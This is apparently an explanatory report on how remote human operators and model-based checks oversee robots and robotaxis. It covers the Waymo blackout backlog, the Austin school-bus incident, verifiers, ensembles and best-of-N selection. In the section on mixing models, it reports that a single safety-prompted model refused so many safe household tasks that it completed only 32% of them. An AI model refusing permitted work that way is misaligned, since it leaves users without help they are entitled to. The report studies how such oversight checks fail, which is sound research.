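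Remote driving tolerates less delay than remote advice because the car is moving during the delay. At 35 miles per hour, a car covers 4.7 metres in 300 milliseconds. A remote driver would be steering from an outdated picture, and each correction would also arrive late. A stopped car that needs one piece of advice doesn't move while it waits, and its own software handles the braking once it sets off.

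Tesla allows remote staff to drive a car directly as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and cannot exceed 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

Other people keep moving while the car stands still. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in ten seconds, so an answer based on a ten-second-old picture may no longer match the street. The important measure is the age of the picture when the robot moves, which includes the time the operator spent thinking.

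Live video helps, and the software can also put a time limit on each answer. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands. Waymo describes a car that held off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This check relied on the car's own sensors detecting the cyclist.

### When many robots ask at once

Network delays vary by fractions of a second, but the wait for a free operator can grow from nothing to many minutes. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city and traffic lights went dark.

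Waymo programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may also request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power outage. The cars sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

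A car that stops to wait for approval is not always safe. There were 63 reported cases of Waymo cars stopped in intersections, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of the cars was keeping a fire engine from a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

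A little arithmetic shows how such a backlog grows. Waymo told the city that it has about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time. Suppose that all 70 can answer any request and that each answer takes ten seconds. The ten seconds are an assumption, and Waymo has not published how many people were working that evening. The team's capacity is then

70 operators ÷ 10 seconds = 7 requests per second, or 420 per minute.

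If 500 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 80 a minute. After 15 minutes, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait almost three minutes. If demand then falls to 400 a minute, the team handles only 20 more requests a minute than arrive, so it needs another hour to clear the queue left by the 15-minute surge.

Harder questions also reduce capacity. If each congested junction takes 15 seconds to understand, the same 70 people can handle only 280 requests a minute. Many of Waymo's staff could not have answered every kind of request, because the company certifies them separately for each type.

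Queues also form when there is enough capacity on average, because requests arrive irregularly. For a single operator, with random arrivals and handling times that vary widely, a standard formula gives the average wait:

wait = h × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here h is the average handling time and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. If requests take ten seconds each, an operator who is busy half the time keeps robots waiting ten seconds on average. If the operator is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 90 seconds. A warehouse with one supervisor could easily have waits this long. A pool of 70 people sharing one queue, each also busy 90% of the time, would keep the average wait under a second because someone is nearly always about to finish.

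A large pool of people offers much less protection when one event makes hundreds of robots ask the same question at once. Waymo bases its staffing on expected mileage and on past request rates by city and time of day, which works for ordinary variation. A factory whose robots share a planner could have the same problem if new packaging or a change in the lighting made all of them uncertain on the same morning.

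Too few staff may not fully explain why robotaxis stalled during the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what the shortage alone would cause. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could mean advising a car that had nowhere to go. Smith also considers whether the wireless network failed or the cars rejected everything the staff suggested. CBS News reports that the cars lost their 5G connection. Waymo's account mentions only the surge in requests, so the public record does not show how much each problem contributed.

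Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request confirmation. It began sending the whole fleet information about power outages, so that a car can identify a dark signal as part of an outage and proceed more decisively. In effect, one piece of information replaces thousands of separate confirmations. The drawback is that no person then checks the individual junction, so the car has to handle it correctly without help.

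Other remedies manage the queue of requests. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers, so the system should withdraw each request as soon as it is resolved, to save staff from reading it. The system can also give priority to a request from a car in front of a fire engine. Zoox's letter says the company monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves work to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

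### A wrong answer in Austin

A prompt answer can still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

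Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The car was right to stop at first, but the human's answer led it to pass illegally. When a robot already stops if in doubt, asking a person can therefore add risk as well as remove it.

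The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and the board has not explained why the agent answered "No" or described what was on the agent's screen. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since Waymo's usual delay from its US centres is a fraction of a second. The stop arms were also still out when the car moved, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them, unless the view was poor or blocked.

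The NTSB investigation opened in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the final report may not appear until early 2027.

Waymo's cars had passed school buses before the Austin incident, for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a software fault. A car yielding to a school bus could drive on because the software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, two months before the incident.

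The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether that update was adequate, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026. The inquiry does not show that remote staff caused the later violations, and the NTSB has described an agent's answer in only one case.

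We also cannot calculate an error rate from the Austin case, because all seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their remote staff help a vehicle. One wrong answer in a thousand would be a serious problem, while one in ten million might compare well with other parts of the system.

### Why the car did not reject the answer

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo, for instance, wrote that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions and that it tests this with each software release. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

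The assurances may still be accurate for collisions. A car can reject a path through a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, whatever the adviser believes. In Austin, the car could have rejected the agent's answer only if it had already had the information it was requesting. Once the agent had said "No", driving on may not have conflicted with anything the software treated as certain.

The same limit applies to a robot arm. A reach or collision test can block an approved motion that would hit the table. But if the person wrongly says the metal bowl is the plastic one, the robot can put it in the microwave without failing either test.

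A robot could protect itself better by combining the answer with its own estimate. Suppose that agents answer questions about school buses wrongly 2% of the time, and that a car puts the chance of active signals at 60%. After a "No", the probability falls to

(0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.98) ≈ 3%.

If the car had started at 95%, the same answer would have left a probability of about 28%, which is far too high to drive past a bus while children are getting on. These numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not published how confident the car was. But it is plausible that a confident car would ask, since Waymo states that its cars sometimes ask for more context even when they could proceed with confidence. When a human answer contradicts a confident detection, the robot should stay where it is and ask again. This relies on well-calibrated confidence, and the KnowNo experiments showed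 that good calibration can't be assumed.

In the example, a second "No" from a reviewer who hasn't seen the first answer would bring the 28% down to below 1% if the two reviewers' errors were independent. But two people looking at the same dim picture may well make the same mistake. If each is wrong 2% of the time and half of those errors come from the picture or the question itself, both will be wrong about 1% of the time, compared with 0.04% if their errors were independent. The second reviewer should therefore get a different camera view or a differently worded question.

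Requiring two people to agree also blocks more good actions, because either of them can wrongly object. It takes more staff time too. If every request in the blackout example needed two answers, the team could handle only 210 requests a minute instead of 420. A second review makes most sense for the few approvals that would let a robot take a dangerous or irreversible action.

### Wording the question

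The question in Austin could be misunderstood. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could answer either. "Active signals" might mean the flashing red lights, the stop arms or both. The wording also left out that the car would drive past the bus if the agent said "No". Nobody has shown that the wording caused the mistake, but each of these weaknesses is easy to fix.

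A clearer request would ask whether red lights are flashing or a stop arm is out, and state what the car will do after each answer. It would offer "cannot tell" as a choice, so that an agent with a poor view does not have to guess. The wording should also be neutral, because "The road looks clear. Proceed?" encourages a yes, and "Are you sure you want to pass a school bus?" encourages a no even if the vehicle is a parked delivery van. Slanting the question towards caution might prevent some false acceptances but cause more false rejections and longer queues.

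Even a neutral question may fail if the person lacks the knowledge to answer it. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a browser game in which people helped a robot in trouble. One participant, the speaker, saw what the robot needed and wrote a single request. Another, the listener, had a few minutes to carry it out and could not ask questions.

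The listeners were either "experts" or "novices", depending on what the game showed them. In a repair task, for example, experts saw parts with made-up names such as "Vornak" and "Torvin", while novices saw the same parts without labels. Other tasks involved steering the robot, finding an object in a building, or finding the robot and then repairing it. The study's 240 participants made 446 requests and 1,302 attempts to carry them out.

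Experts succeeded in 76% of all their attempts and novices in 48%. That gap exaggerates the effect of expertise, because the two groups did not always receive the same requests. On the 321 requests that reached both groups, experts succeeded with 77% and novices with 60%. Only the expert succeeded on 80 of these requests, and only the novice on 26.

The difference was statistically significant in most of the checks, but fell just short of significance when Ekpo and colleagues compared each listener's overall success rate. Its exact size is therefore uncertain.

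The repair task had the largest gap, because novices had no way to find out which part was the Vornak. They did better when the request also described the part's colour or shape. The gap was smallest in the search task, where exploring the building revealed some of the missing information. Speakers knew what their listeners might lack but often failed to make up for it. Listeners who found a request clearer also tended to report a lower workload.

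Requests written by language models had a similar problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrote eight requests, which Ekpo and colleagues gave to 70 listeners. Experts succeeded in 74% of attempts and novices in 57%. Novices did somewhat better with these requests than with those written by people, but the researchers collected the two sets of results separately and do not claim that the models write better requests.

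The listeners in this game helped a robot whose request was correct. They did not have to judge whether a proposed action was wrong, so the percentages are not error rates for human approval. The study shows that one person can understand wording that another does not. An approver who can't tell which part a plan refers to is unlikely to notice that the plan names the wrong part.

For robots like the battery-dismantling arms, this suggests showing the plan in a form that the operator can compare with the bench. A person needs a current picture with the part marked and a short description, such as "the silver screw at the left end of the black cover", rather than the part name and coordinates that suit a program looking for exact matches. The picture should come straight from the camera, because one drawn by the software from the detector's list would show an invented screw as clearly as a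 real one.

### Attention and trust

A marked picture can also mislead the operator. If the software draws a box around a shadow and labels it "screw", the operator may see a screw. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. People also become worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, a separate problem called loss of vigilance.

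How the work is organised determines which problem is more likely. Waymo's staff only respond to requests, so they don't spend long periods watching for rare events. An agent who approves plans at Motional sees the car's proposal first, so automation bias is the more obvious risk. An operator who approves hundreds of robot plans a day, nearly all of them good, could suffer from both problems.

Overall accuracy and speed can hide how often an operator misses hallucinated actions. If one plan in 100 contains a hallucinated action, an operator who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time and very fast, but catches none of the bad plans. The useful measure is how many of the bad plans the operator stops.

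One way to reduce automation bias is to ask the person what they see before showing them what the robot reports. The screen could mark a position on the bench and ask what is there, with "nothing" among the choices. The software would then compare the reply with the plan. An operator who answers "nothing" has caught the invented screw without having to contradict the machine. This takes longer than pressing "Go", so it suits a few critical steps better than a long list. An experiment would be needed to measure how many more errors it catches, because people may also click through these questions carelessly.

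The company letters describe many measures for keeping staff alert and accurate.

| Company | Shift | Breaks | How it checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk | Reviews recorded sessions and investigates errors |
| May Mobility | 7¾ hours | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus lunch | Reviews sessions and recreates poor ones for training |
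| Tesla | 7½ hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus lunch | Audits a random selection of requests |
| Waymo | About 9 hours | Staff can log out when tired | Samples answers and recertifies staff every six months |

The letters describe what the companies do but do not include error rates, so they don't show how well these practices work or whether Aurora's staff make more mistakes in the twelfth hour than May Mobility's do in the seventh. An independent audit found that Waymo's practices matched the industry's guidelines for remote assistance, but that finding does not show how often its agents are wrong.

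Audits of past requests are also limited when bad proposals are rare, because a random sample will contain hardly any of them and will mostly show that people approve good plans.

Seeded test cases can measure how often operators catch faults. Now and then, the system shows the operator a proposal with a known fault, such as a plan to remove a screw that isn't there, and records whether the operator rejects it. The tests also make faults more common, which may help operators stay alert. Zoox's letter mentions regular tests of its remote staff, but does not describe them or give results.

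Reliably estimating how often an operator misses faults takes many test cases. An operator who catches 30 out of 30 could still be missing up to about 10% of faults, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 test cases without a miss. If one request in 100 is a test, that means 30,000 requests, so a company would probably have to combine the results of many operators, and the combined figure could hide one who approves everything.

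The faults must also resemble real ones. An operator can reject an absurd plan without checking the picture, so a better test is a plan that names the right type of screw but the wrong location. The software must never send test plans to the motors, even if the operator approves them. It should also suspend tests during a surge like the one in San Francisco, when each test would lengthen the wait for robots with real requests.

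## How do several models check a task plan?

Software can check a plan before a person sees it, so fewer bad plans reach an operator who might not notice the errors. In the battery-dismantling system, every list on the operator's screen has already passed two checks, one by a language model and one by ordinary code. Systems like this combine a few basic designs.

| Design | How it works | A mistake that gets through |
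|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The system samples several plans and takes the most common one | One that most samples share |
| Choosing among candidates | A verifier examines several plans and picks one | One that appears in every candidate, or that the verifier fails to notice |
| Reviewing one plan | A second model accepts, rejects or comments on a plan | One that looks reasonable given what the reviewer can see |
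| Deterministic check | Code tests the plan against fixed rules | One that no rule covers |

The simplest method is a majority vote. If three samples were each right 76% of the time and their errors were independent, at least two would be right about 85% of the time. The real gain is smaller because samples from one model tend to share errors.

Voting works best on questions with few possible answers, such as whether an instruction is safe. Task plans are harder to vote on because several different plans can be correct. Suppose three of six sampled plans remove the right screws, each in a different order, and two of the others are identical but wrong. A vote that compares whole plans gives each correct plan one vote and the wrong plan two, so the wrong plan wins. A verifier avoids this problem by judging each plan separately.

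### One request in the battery system

*Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, describes each stage in detail. When the operator presses "Capture", software lists the detected parts as text and groups each one with whatever lies on top of it. One example lists a battery cell at (1.304, 0.877, −0.081) with a single screw on it at (1.169, 0.866, 0.032), a second cell with four screws, and a cable. The software also converts the coordinates to the operator's point of view, which helps the model interpret words such as "left".

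Suppose the operator asks for the cell with one screw. The planner, an open language model called Qwen3-32B, is instructed to find the requested part, add anything that blocks it, put the removals in order and check for gaps and duplicates. It answers six times, with different random seeds. The correct list has two lines, the screw and then the cell. Perhaps four answers are correct, one omits the screw and one has a wrong digit in the screw's position.

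The verifier is the same model with different instructions. It receives the scene text, the request and all six lists, and works out its own answer. It then checks each list's format, whether every part appears in the scene, whether the order is right and whether any part appears twice. It must return the first list that passes every check, or nothing if none does. It may not merge or repair lists, since editing could introduce new mistakes.

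A language model can fail to follow such instructions, so the last check is a filter that looks for an exact match in the scene text. If the verifier lets through a screw at 1.168 instead of 1.169, the filter deletes that line.

But the filter keeps the rest of the plan. If the miscopied name was meant for a real screw that holds the cell down, an arm following the remaining plan would try to pull out a cell that is still screwed in place. Each remaining line refers to a real part, but the plan as a whole is hallucinated. A safer filter would reject the whole list and request a new one whenever it found a mismatch.

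The filter also cannot correct a wrong detection. If the detector reports a shadow as a screw, the screw appears in the scene text and passes the filter. If the detector misses a real screw, the planner has no information that this screw must come out first. Only the operator in this chain, who can look at the camera picture, might notice either error before pressing "Go".

A motion planner then turns each line into an approach, a grasp, a retreat and a placement. It checks for collisions between the two arms and limits each arm to 20% of its maximum speed.

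### Accuracy and time

To measure how much the extra stages help, Erdogan and colleagues recorded 200 arrangements of battery parts and used three requests for each. They ran every request three times through each of five versions of the system, for a total of 9,000 runs. A full plan counted as correct only if it exactly matched an acceptable removal order. They also scored the first part in each plan separately, because that score matters most for a robot that replans after every removal.

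| Version | Full plan correct | First part correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 76.1% | 86.6% | 5.57 s |
| Three samples and verifier | 78.7% | 86.3% | 21.93 s |
| Three samples, verifier and filter | 79.6% | 87.1% | 22.15 s |
| Six samples and verifier | 81.6% | 88.8% | 32.50 s |
| Six samples, verifier and filter | 82.4% | 89.4% | 32.74 s |

The largest version eliminated about a quarter of the wrong plans but took almost six times as long, and more than one plan in six was still wrong. If the six samples had failed independently, at least one would have been correct in 99.98% of cases, and a perfect verifier would have found it. So the samples often failed together, the verifier often failed to choose a correct plan, or both. Counting how often the six samples included a correct plan would show which problem matters more.

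The filter raised full-plan accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points, or about 15 more correct plans out of 1,800, and took roughly 0.2 seconds. That is a worthwhile gain for a text search. The experiment didn't test the filter with a single sample, so we don't know how much of the improvement was possible with almost no added time. It also didn't include a majority vote for comparison.

Erdogan and colleagues report that with three samples and no filter, accuracy on the first part fell from 86.6% to 86.3%. They list this change among their significant gains, which must be a mistake.

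Their significance tests have a more general weakness. They treat the 1,800 results for each version as independent, although these come from 600 requests run three times each. If the model fails on a request once, it will probably fail on it again. In the worst case, all three runs of each request have the same outcome, and the 1,800 results carry only as much information as 600 independent ones.

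Based on the reported p-values, this would shrink the test statistic for the comparison between one sample and the largest version from about 6.8 to 3.9, still well above the usual threshold of about 2. Even if all nine runs in a scene always had the same outcome, the statistic would still be about 2.3, so the overall improvement is probably real. The filter's gain with six samples is less certain, because its statistic would fall from about 3.1 to 1.8. All the results come from one bench with five types of part, in controlled conditions.

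Improving the planner may help as much as adding samples. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) tested plans for household service robots, counting invented details and wrongly ordered steps as failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 81% of tasks with a single prompt and in 88% when the researchers split the work into a chain of prompts. This gain is similar to the battery system's and involved no cross-checking, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

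### The trial with volunteers

The seven volunteers used the version with six samples and both checks, and all 14 of their plans matched their requests. At the 82.4% accuracy measured offline, all 14 plans would be correct about 7% of the time. The volunteers may have been lucky, or their requests may have been easier than those in the main test.

The volunteers pressed "Go" after 198 seconds on average. An expert who read the detections and typed in coordinates by hand took an average of 300 seconds over three runs. Erdogan and colleagues present the expert's time only as context, because the volunteers did not also do the task by hand. The expert planned the removal of three parts he chose himself, so the two times may not cover the same amount of work.

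The volunteers rated their workload low, at 15 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire. They did not try any other interface, so the score does not show that checking by several models made the work easier. A system that showed them the first sample after six seconds might have scored just as well until it produced a bad plan.

### Training a verifier on mistakes

The battery system's verifier is a general-purpose model with a special prompt. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) examined whether a verifier needs its own training. Their method, Verifier-Guided Action Selection (VeGAS), checks individual steps of a household task, such as "pick up the apple" or "go to the table".

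At each step, a vision-language model looks at the camera image and proposes 16 actions, with its reasoning for each. The verifier judges every proposal five times. Each time, it writes out an argument and ends with "yes" or "no". The score of an action is

score = number of "yes" verdicts / 5

and the robot carries out the action with the highest score. Repeating the verdict makes the choice less dependent on chance, because one odd verdict changes the score by only 0.2.

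Robot demonstrations rarely include failures, so they give a verifier few examples of mistakes. To supply them, Singhi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite about 11,000 successful attempts as failed ones. In these, the robot might fetch the wrong object, put it in the wrong place or skip a necessary step, such as finding a tennis racket before trying to pick it up. The o3 model also explained why each action in both versions was right or wrong. The researchers then trained the verifier, a small vision-language model, on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions. The planner started from the same small model but learned only from the successful attempts.

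They tested the method on two sets of simulated household tasks. LangR has 800 test instructions, which either reword familiar tasks or change their structure. EB-ALFRED has 300, including long tasks and tasks that require common sense.

| Completed tasks | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 65% | 44% |
| With untrained verifier | 64% | 44% |
| With trained verifier | 71% | 49% |

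The untrained verifier did not improve the results, even with 16 proposals to choose from, so the improvement came from the training. Asking a second copy of the planner for its opinion may therefore not help, although a larger general-purpose model might do better than the small one in this test.

The gains were uneven. Success rose from 25% to 34% on LangR tasks with more objects than in training, but fell from 48% to 41% on EB-ALFRED tasks that describe objects by their appearance. Singhi and colleagues also found that, as the number of model calls grew, the verifier improved faster than a majority vote that used the same number of calls.

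A verifier can only choose from the proposals it gets. At least one proposal was correct in 68% of cases with two proposals and in 89% with ten. These figures are estimates because o3 judged which proposals were correct.

In another test, a verifier that was given only the proposed action and the planner's reasoning, without the camera image, did just as well on LangR and only 1.5 points worse on EB-ALFRED, because the planner's reasoning describes the scene. But if that description mentions an apple that isn't there, a verifier without the image cannot detect the error. The training seems mainly to teach the verifier to spot actions that do not fit the instruction, such as picking up a sponge when the user asked for something used in sport. To catch invented objects, it would also need a check against the detections.

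VeGAS needs 96 model calls per step, 16 for the proposals and 80 for the verdicts. Most of them can run at the same time, so the delay rose only from 3 to 8 seconds. The battery system's four calls (three samples and the verifier) took about four times as long as one, which suggests that running them together on its single graphics card saved little time. An ensemble's delay therefore depends heavily on the hardware as well as on the number of calls.

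VeGAS always carries out the best-scoring action, even if every proposal scores zero. A real robot would need a minimum score below which it abstains or asks a person. Singhi and colleagues tested only in simulators that carry out the chosen actions for the planner, so their results do not cover bad grasps or collisions.

### Reviewing a single plan

A reviewer can also check a single plan and return it for revision. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), a judge model receives a goal and a list of actions. It explains the purpose of each action, marks actions to remove and points out missing ones. The planner then revises the list. A judge given only the goal and the list can detect that the plan omits opening the fridge, but not that the fridge has no milk in it.

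A reviewer is more useful when it has information that the planner lacks or may have overlooked. In *HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a central model divides a task among several robots, and each robot has its own reviewing model with that robot's manual and abilities. A wheeled robot's reviewer can refuse a task that involves stairs, and the central model then assigns it to another robot. A person can step in at any time. All the models are copies of GPT-4o, so they differ in the information they have about the robots rather than in how they reason. Li and colleagues report a 4.76% improvement in task success over earlier methods in simulation, and they also ran the system on real wheeled and legged robots. They compared complete systems, so the result does not show how much the refusals contributed.

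The errors a reviewing model can prevent also depend on what it is allowed to change. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) presents a system that manages a simulated wheat field. One model proposes an action, such as adding 20 units of a fertiliser, and a second may raise or lower the amount but cannot switch to another fertiliser or cancel the action. Fixed code then checks that the action is valid and within limits. If the first model treats the wrong deficiency, the reviewer can reduce the dose but can't stop the treatment, and the code will accept any valid dose within the limits. A robot's reviewer with the same powers could slow down a reach for the wrong object but not prevent it.

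### A comparison in a simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares several kinds of check on the same problems. The study uses a simulated chemical plant and no robots, but it is useful here because a language model proposes physical actions and the simulation shows their effects.

The plant makes acetone. In 20 scenarios, the researchers introduced faults such as failed pumps, a leak or a false pressure reading. Without intervention, the plant shut down in 18 of them. A language model could respond with up to three commands at a time, such as starting a standby pump or reducing the feed.

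Every command first had to pass an executability check, which tests whether the command exists, names a real target and stays within the permitted range. One version of the system stopped there. The others added one of the following:

- A second call to the same model reviews the proposal against written criteria and accepts or rejects it.
- A digital twin, which is a simulation of the plant, predicts the next 30 minutes and compares the proposal with doing nothing.
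- Fixed rules require a written record for each proposal. Code checks that the cited measurements exist, that the record names the hazard, and that the action follows procedure and is within the model's authority.
- The fixed rules apply first, followed by a 30-minute simulation that can veto the action.

The rules exclude the model's own diagnosis as evidence, much as the battery system requires an exact match with the detections. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a shutdown. In the "repeated" runs, the model could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the "event-driven" runs, it acted once and then again only after a new serious alarm or pump failure.

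| Check after executability | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano, event-driven | Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | Time per decision, GPT-5 nano, event-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 13 | 8 s |
| Second call to the same model | 11 | 6 | 15 | 20 s |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 12 | 118 s |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 7 | 28 s |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 | 99 s |

Review by the same model was unreliable. It prevented one shutdown in one set of runs and was followed by two more shutdowns in each of the other two. Fixed rules had the fewest shutdowns, or tied for the fewest, in all three sets. They did not help with Qwen3 8B, where they led to eight shutdowns and every other version had seven, or with Mistral 7B, where all five versions had seven.

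One scenario shows why it isn't enough to check that a command can be executed. A drum was leaking, and the model responded with a valid command to lower the drum's target level. The plant then drew off even more liquid and shut down after about 23 minutes, whereas it would have run for 46 if the model had done nothing. The digital twin rejected such commands because it predicted the falling level, and the system reduced the plant's throughput instead.

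The fixed rules helped the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, by far the most. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, it did nothing when it had no further check, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the required record and receiving reasons for rejections may have guided the model towards a useful command, so blocking bad commands may not be the main reason the rules helped. The equivalent for a robot planner would be having to cite the detection behind each object it names.

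Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two shutdowns could be chance. The researchers also paused the plant while the system made its decisions, so the plant did not change during the digital twin's two minutes. The twin was a perfect copy of the plant, but a robot's simulator has to estimate friction, weight and the positions of hidden objects, so it would sometimes predict success for a plan that fails.

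False rejections were harmful in this setting, because a faulty plant gets worse while the system waits. Designers can use stricter rules for a robot that can safely wait.

### Mixing different models

All six samples in the battery system come from one model. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of different models might do better for a similar amount of computation, but they have not tested one. When they tried eight open models five times each as planners, only Qwen3-32B produced a usable plan every time. Three others succeeded twice and the remaining four never did, mostly because they broke the required format, added explanations or took longer than three minutes. These results hint at a practical obstacle, since an ensemble gains little from a model whose answers the software cannot read. Larger commercial models might follow the format more reliably.

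In simulated tests on EB-ALFRED, VeGAS's small verifier, built on a Qwen model, also improved planners from other model families. Success rose from 24% to 35% with InternVL-3.5-38B and from 19% to 23% with Gemma-3-27B. A trained verifier can therefore help a much larger planner that was not used in its training. The tests do not show whether using a different model family helped, because the verifier also had special training.

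*MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025), the closest study of a mixed group, uses a debate between models to screen household instructions for danger. Several models each label an instruction safe or unsafe and give reasons. A critic model scores their arguments from 0 to 100 for logic, coverage of risks, evidence and clarity. An argument loses points for evidence if it relies on something invented, such as a broken wire that nobody mentioned. The models then read the scores and each other's arguments and may change their answers. The debate ends once they all agree, and if they still disagree after the last round, the majority decides.

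In the main test, where every role used GPT-4, the system rejected 92% of dangerous instructions and the robot completed 73% of the safe tasks. A single model with a safety prompt rejected 85% of dangerous instructions but completed only 32% of the safe tasks, because it refused so many. The test included pairs of similar instructions, such as putting a metal bowl or a ceramic bowl in the microwave, which a model can't tell apart by reacting to the word "microwave" alone.

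Wang and colleagues then varied the models. With GPT-4o or Qwen as the critic, the system still worked well when the debaters were weaker Llama 3 models. A weak critic with strong debaters did much worse. This suggests that a team with one strong model and several weaker ones should use the strong one as the critic. The experiment varied the models' strength and family together, so it does not show that diversity itself reduces errors. The system also checked instructions before any planning, so a safe instruction such as "bring me the apple" would pass even if the planner later invented an apple.

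No published test seems to have used a mixed-model ensemble to check task plans on a physical robot. Such a test could use the battery system to compare six samples from one model with two samples from each of three models. The models would need similar accuracy on their own, and both conditions would need the same verifier and filter, so that any difference in the number of wrong plans came from mixing models.

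## How are motion commands checked while the robot is moving?

An approved plan may tell a robot to remove the silver screw, but a motion policy still has to produce the reach, the grip and the pull. No plan check can catch a gripper that closes a centimetre short of the screw. Checks on motion commands also have to run again and again, because the policy issues new commands throughout the task. Most of them use best-of-N selection, a cycle with four steps:

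1. The VLA draws N candidate action chunks for the current camera image and instruction.
2. A scoring method gives each candidate a number.
3. The robot executes the candidate with the highest score, or the first part of it.
4. The cameras take new images and the cycle starts again.

The candidates differ because the VLA generates them partly at random, either by sampling tokens or by starting from different noise each time.

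Like VeGAS, best-of-N selection always executes one of its candidates, even if all N reach for a screw that isn't there. The system can avoid this only if it also sets a minimum score and abstains when no candidate meets it.

### Why the scorer matters more than the number of candidates

In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) measured how much selecting among candidate actions could reduce error if the scorer were perfect. They took 1,000 moments from recordings of expert demonstrations on a robot arm, generated 10,000 candidate actions for each, and calculated how far each candidate was from the expert's action. A scorer that always picked the closest of the 10,000 candidates would cut the error of OpenVLA, a widely used open VLA, by 59%. Picking the closest of just over 100 random actions would beat OpenVLA's single best prediction.

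The error e fell with the number of candidates k roughly as

log e ≈ log a + b log k

where a and b are constants fitted to the data and b is negative. Each doubling of k therefore removes about the same share of the remaining error. If the rule held over the whole range, that share would be 6 or 7%.

A real scorer captures only part of this gain because it has to choose without access to the expert's action. With 64 candidates, the verifier that Kwok and colleagues trained cut the error by 21%. An earlier verifier, V-GPS, cut it by 6%, and its choices got worse with more than eight candidates. A larger set contains more good actions, but also more bad ones that the scorer rates too highly.

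### RoboMonkey

Kwok and colleagues' RoboMonkey system uses a verifier about as large as the policy it checks. The verifier's training data came from a public collection of more than 40,000 recordings of a small WidowX arm in 24 environments. For moments in these recordings, a VLA proposed several actions. Software kept a few that were clearly different, paired them up, and marked the action in each pair that was closer to the expert's as the winner. This produced 20 million comparisons without human labelling.

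The researchers used the comparisons to train LLaVA-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, to give each action a score R. Training adjusts the scores so that

Pr(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

matches the comparisons, where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An extra term encourages a larger gap between the scores when one action is much closer to the expert's. On 10,000 pairs of clearly different actions, the verifier's precision was 84% and its recall 87%, so it still got a fair number of easy comparisons wrong.

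On the real robot, OpenVLA first generates five actions. Each consists of three numbers for movement, three for rotation and one that opens or closes the gripper. The software fits a Gaussian bell curve to the movements and rotations and chooses the gripper setting by majority vote. It then draws 16 new candidates from the curve, which takes almost no time, and the verifier scores them.

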